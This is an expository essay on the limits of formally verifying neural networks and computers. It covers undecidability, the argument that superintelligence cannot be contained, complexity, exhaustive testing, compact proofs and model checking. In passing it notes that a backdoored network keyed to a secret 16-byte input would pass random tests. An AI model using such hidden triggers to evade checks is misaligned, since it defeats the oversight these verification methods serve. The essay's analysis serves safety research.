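# Why finiteness of a neural network gives little practical assurance about its behaviour

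## The argument from finiteness and the ideas needed to test it

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples until the outputs are close to the ones the engineers want. Networks now sort images, steer vehicles and write text, but hardly any come with a guarantee about inputs that nobody has tried. Formal verification, a branch of computer science that has been used for longer on circuits and ordinary software, tries to supply such guarantees by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property on every input it could receive.

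Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to guarantee how advanced AI will behave. Pessimists cite theorems from the 1930s and 1950s showing that no algorithm can settle questions about the behaviour of every program. A common reply is that these theorems apply to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of internal configurations, and a long enough search through them would answer any question about what the machine does. This reply, the argument from finiteness, is logically correct. It is much less clear how useful it is to someone who needs a guarantee next year from existing computers, and judging that requires some technical terms.

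### What a network computes and what a verifier does

The smallest part of a network is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the networks that researchers most often verify, this function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with two inputs computes

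max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

If a unit has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant b of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Inputs of 0 and 1 give −2, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0. A layer is a set of such units that all take the same inputs. The simplest kind of network is a stack of layers, where each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

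A language model is built from similar parts in a more complex arrangement. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the context (the tokens so far, up to a maximum number) as input and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Other software then picks a token, usually using a random number, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

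Verifying a network requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the property the network is meant to have. "The network is safe" is too vague to verify, but "whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1" is precise enough. The unit above meets this specification because the sum is largest when the inputs are 1 and 0, where it equals 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. This calculation covers every pair of numbers in the range without trying them one by one.

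A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs or searches for an input that violates the specification. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound but useless, while one that always returns "proved" is complete but dangerous because it also accepts false properties.

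### Halting, Rice's theorem and a claim about superintelligence

The Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, has a finite table of rules and an endless tape to write on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the machine's current state and the symbol it is scanning completely determine what it does next. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

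No algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a procedure called *halts* could. A programmer could then write a program *g* that runs *halts* on *g* itself and does the opposite of what is predicted, looping forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it loops. Either way the prediction is wrong, so no such procedure exists. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. A decidable question is one that some algorithm always answers correctly after finitely many steps, however many those are.

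In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states his theorem as follows: any nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines is undecidable. A property is extensional if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Whether a program ever returns a wrong square root is such a property. Whether a machine's description has fewer than a hundred states is not extensional, and can be decided by counting them. The paper also proves the theorem for an idealised form of recurrent neural network, a kind that feeds its own results back in as inputs, so switching from programs to networks does not by itself avoid undecidability.

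*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this to AI safety. It supposes a procedure Harm(R, D) that reports whether a program R, run on data D, will harm humans. It then constructs a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then executes an instruction to harm humans. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I. A working Harm procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

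To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, they also assume that such a machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine, on data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. They set aside formal verification as a technique for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", useful for tasks like train scheduling.

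The claim spread. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, reported that controlling such a system "would not be possible". *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) carries the halting problem over from Turing machines "by extension" to digital computers and artificial agents. The argument from finiteness is an objection to exactly that step. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, still cites Alfonseca and colleagues for the limits of monitoring an AI system while it runs.

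They were more cautious in the paper than its reception suggests. They acknowledge that many individual programs remain predictable despite the halting problem. They also concede that approximate methods might still be used to judge whether a machine is harmful, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. This concession is missing from the first version, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) posted under the same title.

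### Why the reply from finite memory is right

A finite-state machine moves in separate steps among a finite number of "configurations or states", according to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition, quoted by Shores (2009) in *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory*. Every physical computer fits this description. A computer with M bits of memory in total, including registers and disks, has at most 2^M configurations. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*.

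Two bits are enough to see how the proof works. They allow four configurations: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The two machines below differ in a single rule.

| Configuration now | Next, machine A | Next, machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | halt | halt |

Both machines start at 00. Machine B passes through 01 and 10, reaches 11 after three steps and halts. Machine A passes through 01 and 10 and then returns to 01. Its rules are deterministic, meaning that each configuration has one fixed successor, so 10 must follow 01 again. Three steps are therefore enough to show that Machine A will alternate between 01 and 10 forever.

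In general, a deterministic machine with N configurations that runs for N steps without halting has been through N + 1 configurations, counting the one it started in. Only N different configurations exist, so at least one has occurred twice, and the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. Running the machine for N steps therefore decides whether it ever halts. Arnould's blog post *Rant: PCs ain't no Turing Machines*, which argues against the idea that mathematics forbids a perfect antivirus program, gives the same proof with a bound of N + 1 steps.

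The method can check much more than halting. Machine A's record shows that it visits only 00, 01 and 10, which proves the specification "this machine never enters 11 from 00". A machine that receives inputs needs a branching search, in which the checker follows every possible input from each configuration it has found. The checker treats random numbers as another input. The search still ends, because it can never find more than N configurations.

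Turing's contradiction does not come back because it requires a program *g* that contains a working copy of its own checker, and a machine with M bits has no room for one. The checker must store a copy of the machine's M bits and a counter that goes up to 2^M, which takes roughly another M bits, so it needs about twice the memory of the machine it tests.

So the theorems of Turing and Rice do not show that questions about a network on fixed hardware are undecidable. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that networks whose internal values are real numbers of unlimited precision could in theory compute things that no Turing machine can, because each such number holds infinitely many bits. Such results do not carry over to networks on conventional computers, which hold only finitely many bits.

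The reply covers only questions that can be stated in terms of the machine's own configurations, inputs and outputs, such as whether it halts. Whether it will harm humans is a question about the outside world, and Alfonseca and colleagues state it in terms of the machine only by assuming an explicit instruction that does harm. For a real system, someone would first have to specify which outputs count as harmful in which circumstances, and finite memory doesn't help with that.

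### Minsky's warning

The standard caution about this argument is nearly as old as the argument's use in textbooks. In *Computation*, Minsky (1967) stated the theorem that any finite-state machine left to itself eventually enters a repeating cycle, whose length is at most the number of its states. He immediately added (p. 25) that, given the magnitudes involved, readers should suspect that arguments based only on finiteness "may not carry a great deal of significance".

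Minsky's example was a computer with a million parts, each with two states, which gives it 2^1,000,000 configurations, or about 10^301,030. Even if the machine ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, he wrote, "the aeons of galactic evolution would be as nothing" compared to the time it would need for one trip through such a cycle.

A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than a single photograph from a phone. Faster computers do not help much either, because each extra bit doubles the work. A computer that tried a billion billion configurations every second would get through about 3 × 10^25 in a year, or roughly 2^85, which is enough to exhaust a memory of 85 bits, or just under eleven bytes. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it would have reached about 118 bits.

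A question is tractable if real computers can answer it with the time and memory they have. The step-counting proof shows that a question is decidable, but not that it is tractable.

Minsky's book also covers neural networks. It proves that for every finite-state machine, there is a network of simple on-off neurons that can simulate it, according to *Minsky's neural automata*, an online commentary on the relevant chapter. Neural networks as a class can therefore have state diagrams as complex as those of any finite computer.

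The huge number measures only the work of visiting configurations one at a time, and it may be possible to prove something about all of them without doing so. Suppose a machine has a million switches and a rule that never touches the first one. If the first switch starts in the off position, it stays off. This one-sentence argument covers every configuration the machine could enter, up to 2^999,999 of them, and it would work just as well with infinitely many switches.

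### Proofs about one program at a time

The switch example points to a different answer to the pessimists, which doesn't rely on finite memory. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program, but leaves open whether someone can prove something about a particular program. This is the central criticism in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The response points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers likewise reason successfully about particular programs every day.

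Programmers can also write in a style that makes proofs easy. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* drew the pessimistic conclusion for AIs that inspect each other's code, and a commenter brought up the programming languages Idris and Coq. Their built-in checks reject any program that they cannot show to halt. Every program that passes is therefore certain to halt, but some harmless programs fail and have to be rewritten.

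Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that solving the problems people care about does not obviously require one that does. This seems right, and the assumption is also weaker than it looks. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but that does not stop us from proving things about what it does when running one known program. CSER does concede that AI programs may be complex enough to have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

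Alfonseca and colleagues supply a good test case, the busy beaver. This is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and halts after writing as many symbols as any halting machine with the same number of states can write. No general algorithm can identify busy beavers. When their article came out, experts believed that about forty unresolved machines with five states ran forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a proof that a computer checked line by line. The participants found arguments that fitted the particular machines. Finiteness did not help, because the machines' tapes are infinite.

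In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to show that the impossibility still holds for finite systems. He accepts that exhaustive search decides any question about one fixed finite system, but argues that a guarantee for a self-modifying AI would have to hold across all possible finite hardware configurations. He then applies a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures.

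The theorem is sound, but its relevance to a deployed system is doubtful. It concerns all finite structures, with no upper limit on their size, whereas a data centre's size is limited. A program that rewrites itself inside a fixed memory still moves among the same 2^M configurations, and each rewrite is just another step between them. Trakhtenbrot's result would matter for a system that could keep acquiring memory without limit. For any other system, the paper's second objection, about the amount of computation required, is more serious.

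### Degrees of hardness

Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with their size. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube, and they often treat the problems solvable in polynomial time as roughly the tractable ones. Exponential time is much worse, because each small addition to the problem multiplies the work.

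The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. A familiar example is Sudoku on ever larger grids, where a finished grid is easy to check but may take a very long time to fill in.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is the puzzle in which a player slides cars around a crowded car park until one of them can drive out. Storing the cars' positions takes little memory, but on large boards even the shortest solution can need exponentially many moves. Deciding whether a machine with M bits ever reaches a forbidden configuration is the same kind of problem, with bits in place of cars.

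EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory as well. One example involves the search patterns that programmers use to find telephone numbers or dates in a text. If a pattern can include the instruction "this part, twice over", then twenty of these instructions, nested one inside another, can describe more than a million repetitions in a line or two. Deciding whether two such patterns match exactly the same texts is among the hardest problems in EXPSPACE.

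A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most specialists believe that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, though nobody has proved it. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no such algorithms.

Questions about neural networks fall at several of these levels. Großmann lists verifying simple properties of ReLU networks as NP-complete, and verifying one type of transformer, the architecture behind language models, as EXPSPACE-complete. The reachability problem is to decide whether some permitted input makes a network produce an output in a given set, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also classes it as NP-complete. All of these problems are decidable, but the machine's finiteness does not by itself reduce the computation needed to solve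 them.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that if PSPACE-complete problems have no fast algorithms, no verifier for sufficiently rich specifications can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Exhaustive search is sound and complete but intractable. A verifier built for practical use is more often sound but incomplete, so it sometimes runs out of time or returns "unknown" for a network that satisfies the specification.

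The paper illustrates the trilemma with chess, an example that needs some care. By the paper's count, an ordinary board has about 10^44 positions, far too many to search. But complexity classes describe how the effort grows as boards get larger, and the standard board is one fixed case. A particular network with its weights already set is also a fixed case. Worst-case results therefore don't prove that this network is hard to verify, just as Rice's theorem doesn't prove that a particular program is unpredictable. Großmann concedes this for restricted systems, and Arnould makes the same point about a perfect antivirus program, whose running time on a particular download can't be predicted from a growth rate.

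## Checking every input: a 32-bit function and a small transformer

For a small enough system, the exhaustive search that the argument from finiteness relies on is routine engineering. The sine function in a mathematical library takes one number and returns another. A 32-bit input has 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible values, and a processor that tests a billion of them per second finishes in 4.3 seconds. Real tests take longer because each result must be compared with a correct answer. According to a comment in the test code of the Rust programming language, a run over all 32-bit numbers takes about an hour, which is roughly 1.2 million numbers per second.

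If the run ends without an error, it proves the function correct, because every input has been tested. This holds as long as the function always returns the same output for the same input.

### Libraries that pass on every input

A 32-bit number in the usual floating-point format has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits, so the exact value of a sine almost never fits. At best, a library can return the nearest representable number, which is called correct rounding. IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic, requires correct rounding for square roots but only recommends it for functions like sine. Different libraries can therefore return different results for the same input.

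*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen libraries of mathematical functions. It tests every 32-bit function of one argument on all its inputs and checks the results against GNU MPFR, which calculates to as many digits as the user wants. All such functions in the LLVM library were correctly rounded, and so were 30 in the GNU C library. In several libraries, though, the logarithm of the gamma function is wrong by up to 7.5 million times the gap between neighbouring representable numbers.

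The GNU functions that passed use code from CORE-MATH, a project that writes correctly rounded functions for other libraries to adopt. A single command in its software tests a function on every 32-bit input, by default in all four standard rounding modes (to nearest, towards zero, up and down). Another project, RLIBM, uses enumeration to build its functions. Its programs compute the range of values that would round to the right answer for each input, then search for polynomials whose values fall within those ranges. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports correct results on every 32-bit input for ten functions.

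Testing every input checks a function only under the conditions of the test. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent is correct on every input when rounding to nearest. But Gladman and colleagues found that, for an input of about 9.01, it returns 1 even when set to round towards zero. The exact result is slightly below 1, so the correct answer in that mode is 0.99999994. The rounding mode is in effect a second input, which a test in one mode leaves out.

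A function designed for one number format can give wrong results when a program uses it to produce numbers in a shorter format, because the results are rounded twice. For example, 3.46 rounds to 3, but rounding it first to 3.5 and then to a whole number gives 4. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) describes this problem. With a 31-bit format, CORE-MATH's sine function gave wrong answers for more than 200 million inputs. The paper introduces 24 functions that are correct for all formats from 10 to 32 bits, in all four rounding modes.

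### From 32 bits to 64 and 128

Doubling the length of the input squares the number of cases. The times below assume a billion tests per second on each processor.

| Input | Cases | One processor | A million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 2^32 | 4.3 seconds | 4.3 microseconds |
| One 64-bit number, or two 32-bit numbers | 2^64 | 585 years | about 5 hours |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 2^128 | about 10^22 years | about 10^16 years |

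The last figure is nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. In one year, the million processors could test about 2^75 cases, so that is roughly the practical limit for anyone with a very large budget. Most people's limit is lower. Gladman and colleagues put 2^64 cases beyond "academic resources", and each of their tests takes far less computation than running a large network. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 2^6,272 possible values, and a language model's context has many more.

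For 64-bit functions, Gladman and colleagues use a guided search instead of checking every input. Their program splits the range of inputs in two, tries a million or more random values in each half, and continues in the parts where it found the largest errors. This gives only a lower limit on the worst error, since the search may miss a larger one. They note that people have since found larger errors than some of the maximums listed in the GNU library's documentation.

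Makers of correctly rounded 64-bit functions can do better than this by combining proof and search. A presentation by CORE-MATH (2022) outlines the method. The function first makes a quick calculation with 10 to 15 more bits than the answer needs, and the designers prove a limit on its error. For most inputs, that limit leaves only one possible rounded answer. Inputs are difficult when the exact result lies very close to halfway between two representable numbers, just as a quantity known only to lie between 2.4999 and 2.5001 could round to either 2 or 3. For these inputs, the function switches to a slower, more accurate calculation.

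To decide how accurate this second calculation must be, the designers need to know how close any result can come to a halfway point. Lefèvre and Muller reported the results of a four-year search for these worst cases in the main 64-bit functions. Programs for this purpose replace the function with a simple polynomial on a short interval, then use number theory to show that most intervals contain no difficult input, so they don't have to try every input.

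Finiteness guarantees that some fixed accuracy is always enough, because among finitely many results that are not exactly halfway, one must be closest to halfway. But it doesn't show what that accuracy is, and finding out took error analysis, number theory and years of computing. According to Reliable Computing's *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats*, CORE-MATH now covers nearly all the 64-bit functions in the current C standard.

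All of these results also depend on a trusted specification. Sine has an agreed definition, and MPFR can calculate it to any accuracy. No such reference exists for whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, so even if we recorded a network's output for every photograph, we could not check whether those outputs were correct.

### A transformer with 16.8 million inputs

Picking the largest number in a short list has a clear right answer and few enough possible inputs to check them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to do it. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible sequences, and training used fewer than 2.5% of them.

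The brute-force proof runs a network on every sequence and counts the correct answers, which gives the network's exact accuracy and identifies every sequence that fails. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network. The proof takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, and Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because brute force was not feasible for longer ones.

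They then looked for proofs that needed less computation, using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned. These networks have a single attention head, a component that scores each number in the list, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the four positions in those proportions. Larger numbers get higher scores, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention weight as a number 1 smaller. With the list 5, 20, 19, 7, the 20 gets about 77% of the weight and the 19 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but few lists contain only such small numbers.

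A compact proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a record of running that calculation on one set of weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. At one extreme, an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, and at the other, brute force checks every input.

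The first shortcut works because the head's output is a weighted mixture. In the list 9, 23, 50, 31, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 31. Suppose the network outputs 50 for every list that ends in 31 and contains only 50, 31 and 9, and also for every such list with 23 in place of 9. Then it must output 50 for the original list, because a blend of 9 and 23 cannot push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. The amount of computation now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 numbers) instead of rising by a factor of 64 with each extra position in the list.

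Further shortcuts bring the amount of computation close to the square of the vocabulary size. They replace the attention scores with a simpler approximation and assume the worst case for the approximation error. They also count some lists as failures without checking them, such as those where another number is too close to the largest. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies altogether, and the table gives average results for four of them.

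| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 31.6% | 2^21 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof cuts computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. This saving grows with vocabulary size, so a trade that looks poor with 64 numbers may look better for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, since 50,000 cubed is 50,000 times as large as 50,000 squared.

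All four rows describe the same 151 networks, so a lower guarantee does not mean a worse network. The proofs are sound but incomplete, and they fail to certify many lists that the networks get right.

The cubic proof's advantage over enumeration grows quickly with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues also trained networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. With 20 numbers there are 2^120 possible lists, and brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which they estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. It still uses enumeration, but over combinations of three numbers rather than whole lists. Knowing that the number of lists is finite didn't help with the rest of the proof, which required a theorem about weighted mixtures and an understanding of what the networks had learned.

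Gross and colleagues point out that exhaustive checking can work even on some infinite sets of inputs, a result from the theory of computation. Suppose a program reads an endless stream of bits and, whatever the stream, always gives a verdict after reading finitely many of them. Then a single limit, say 20 bits, holds for all streams, and trying the 2^20 possible beginnings covers every infinite stream. The search is finite because the program's structure makes its verdict depend on only a small part of the input.

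### Why small errors become large ones

The proofs that take less computation lose accuracy because small parts of the networks' matrices remain unexplained. These networks compute attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Nearly all of the product follows one simple pattern, in which larger input numbers get higher scores. Once the main patterns are removed from each matrix, the remainder looks like noise.

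In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this noise shifts the scores by less than 1.85 relative to each other. On the same scale, increasing the input number by 1 raises the score by about 7, so the noise is too weak to make the network score 19 above 20. Proving this directly requires multiplying out all four matrices, the lengthy computation that the shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

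A method that takes less computation measures the size of the noise in each matrix separately and multiplies the four sizes together. The sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, which limits the shift to 2,732. From 0 to 63, the scores span only about 440, so a shift that large could put the numbers in any order, and the limit guarantees nothing useful. More careful methods reduced the limit to 5.67 but needed more computation.

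The limit is so far from the truth because a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the noise in each matrix lines up perfectly with the noise in the next. In the real network, the noise mostly cancels out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this cancellation, so a proof would have to check it by brute-force calculation.

Another obstacle is that a person has to write a new proof for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and tries to remove it with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the internal values of a model's layers in terms of a shared set of recurring patterns. In principle, a program could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The error in the description at layer *l* obeys the rule

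error at layer *l* ≤ K × (error at layer *l* − 1) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of just 0.01, the limit after ten layers is already about 295.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but not for the whole model, because the errors were still too large. They reduced one source of error, the interaction between patterns, by training the crosscoder so that a single pattern dominates at each unit. The dominant pattern's average share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description.

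Proofs of this kind have so far been more useful for judging explanations than for certifying networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation of a network should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Results from small networks trained on algebra problems support this. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a more detailed explanation of these networks improved the bound without making the proof longer.

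### What random testing can establish

When a system has too many inputs to enumerate and nobody understands it well enough to write a proof, testers can try a random sample. If the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this chance is about e^−3, or 5%. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a rate above about 1% at this confidence level, but not a rate of 0.5%.

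Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that using this upper bound as an estimate in order to be cautious may backfire. They prefer to combine the test results with what people already know about the risk.

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so finiteness does not strengthen the guarantee. A million passes give a limit of three failures per million whether the inputs are 32-bit numbers, 128-bit numbers or points on a continuous line. The size of a finite input set only affects how many bad inputs may remain, which is up to about 13,000 among the 2^32 and about 10^33 among the 2^128. Enumeration is better for small sets. Showing by random testing that fewer than one 32-bit input in 2^32 fails would take about 13 billion samples, three times as many as testing every input.

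Rare failures take many tests to rule out in this way, because a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that knowledge of a network's structure can reduce the number needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. This method works only if the conditions are independent, which the tester has to establish from the structure of the network.

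*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) puts a version of this idea into practice. Its program calculates how each layer changes a statistical description of the inputs (their averages, how they vary together and some finer corrections), without running any sample inputs through the network. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the program was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling at estimating the average output, and its advantage grew when it estimated the probability of rarer events. The networks were untrained, though, with random weights. The method also gives estimates rather than proofs, so it doesn't have to assume that all the errors add up in the same direction.

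Both sampling and ARC's estimates describe a network's behaviour on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. The 3/n limit no longer applies if the system later meets a different mix of inputs, or if an attacker chooses them. Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 16-byte code. There are 2^128 such codes, so a billion billion random tests would have about a 3 in 10^21 chance of including the right one. If the network passed every test, the results would support a failure rate below 3 in 10^18 on random inputs, but someone who knew the code could still make it fail every time.

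## Model checking hardware: state explosion and searches of limited depth

A function like sine always gives the same output for the same input. Most digital circuits are harder to check because they store values, so their behaviour also depends on earlier inputs. Even so, searching through states works best for hardware. A chip has a fixed number of parts, and its designers can usually write down exactly what it should do. Mistakes are also expensive to correct once the chip is on sale, so manufacturers will pay for proofs. Hardware is therefore where the argument from finiteness is most likely to have practical value.

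### How the number of states explodes

Model checking means automatically checking a property over all the states that a finite-state model can reach. The model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, and a rule that determines which states can follow which.

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, give a small example in which two programs share a resource, such as a printer. The state has one bit for each program, which is 1 while that program is using the printer. The system starts in 00, can move to 10 or 01, and returns from either to 00. The specification forbids 11. A search from 00 finds 10 and 01 and then no new states, which proves that the two programs never print at once. If a designer mistakenly adds a step from 10 to 11, the search finds the path 00, 10, 11. Engineers call such a path a counterexample,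 and it shows them how the error occurs.

Real circuits have far more states, since n one-bit registers have 2^n possible states. When components run side by side, their numbers of states multiply, because each state of one can occur with each state of the others. Ten components with 16 states each have 16^10 combined states, about a trillion, which a computer can check in 18 minutes at a billion per second. Twenty such components would take it 38 million years. This exponential growth is called state explosion. A short description can therefore define an enormous system. For example, an n-bit counter needs only about n registers and a number of logic gates proportional to n, but it runs through 2^n states.

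The model checkers of the early 1980s listed states one at a time. According to the survey by Biere and colleagues, they could handle systems with a few million states. A circuit with only 22 one-bit registers can have more than four million states.

### Describing sets of states with diagrams

Model checking progressed by describing sets of states with formulas instead of listing every state. For example, in a system with two bits, v₁ and v₂, the formula "v₁ or v₂" describes the set of states 11, 01 and 10. In a system with a hundred bits, the same formula describes three quarters of the 2^100 possible states.

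A binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits, always asked in the same order, which ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges identical parts and leaves out questions whose answer makes no difference. For the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)", four questions replace a table of 16 rows. For a given order of questions, each set has exactly one diagram, so a program can tell very quickly whether two sets are the same.

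The order of the questions greatly affects the size of the diagram. Suppose a formula has 20 pairs of bits and is true when both bits of at least one pair are 1. If the questions go through the bits pair by pair, the diagram needs 40 of them. If they cover the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits, the diagram needs a separate branch for each combination of the first 20 answers, and about 2.1 million questions in total. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, introduced this form of diagram and efficient procedures for combining such diagrams. He acknowledged that some functions need diagrams of exponential size, but found that many functions in typical applications do not.

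*Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) turned these diagrams into a general verification method. The program stores the initial states as one diagram and the transition rule, which relates the current bits to the next ones, as another. It combines the two to get a diagram of every state one step away and adds those states to the set reached so far. It repeats this from the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new. If the final set contains no forbidden state, the property holds.

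Finiteness guarantees only that the procedure eventually stops, because the set can only grow and there are finitely many states to add. Whether the program finishes in minutes or runs out of memory depends on how large the diagrams become.

Burch and colleagues tested simple processor pipelines. Each one reads two numbers from a set of four registers, combines them, and writes the result back, starting a new instruction before the previous one has finished. The specification for one version requires the target register to hold the exclusive-or of the two numbers three clock cycles later. A pipeline with 12-bit registers has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. Visiting them at a billion per second would take nearly five trillion years. For an 8-bit version, the transition rule fitted into a diagram with 42,000 nodes, and the proof took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

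The method worked because these circuits are regular. In an exclusive-or, each bit of the result depends only on the two input bits in the same position. Addition also needs a single carry bit from the position before. Burch and colleagues ordered the questions so that all the bits in one position came together, and only a fixed number of signals passed from each group to the next. Making the registers one bit wider then adds one block of roughly constant size to the diagram, although it multiplies the number of states by at least 16. But they describe the diagrams as a heuristic that leaves the worst case as bad as before, and they warn that a pipeline with a multiply instruction would quickly become unmanageable.

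### Why multiplication is a problem

A bit in the middle of a product depends on nearly all the bits of both factors, so no order of questions keeps the groups separate. Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that a diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in any order, so its size must grow exponentially with n.

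For 64-bit numbers that minimum is only 256 nodes, which would be no obstacle. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised it to 2^(n/2)/96, or about 45 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and 2 × 10^17 for 128-bit numbers. Computers can store a diagram of the first size but not the second, and both figures are lower limits for a single bit of the answer.

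Experiments on much smaller numbers ran into the same difficulty. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) checked a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. They compared its output, one bit at a time, with the output of a circuit that multiplies in a single step. A checker based on diagrams took 67 seconds for bit 5, 258 for bit 6 and 1,741 for bit 7. The run stopped at bit 8, which needed more than a gigabyte of memory. A program that searched for contradictions in a logical formula, without building diagrams, proved all 16 bits correct in about 18 minutes.

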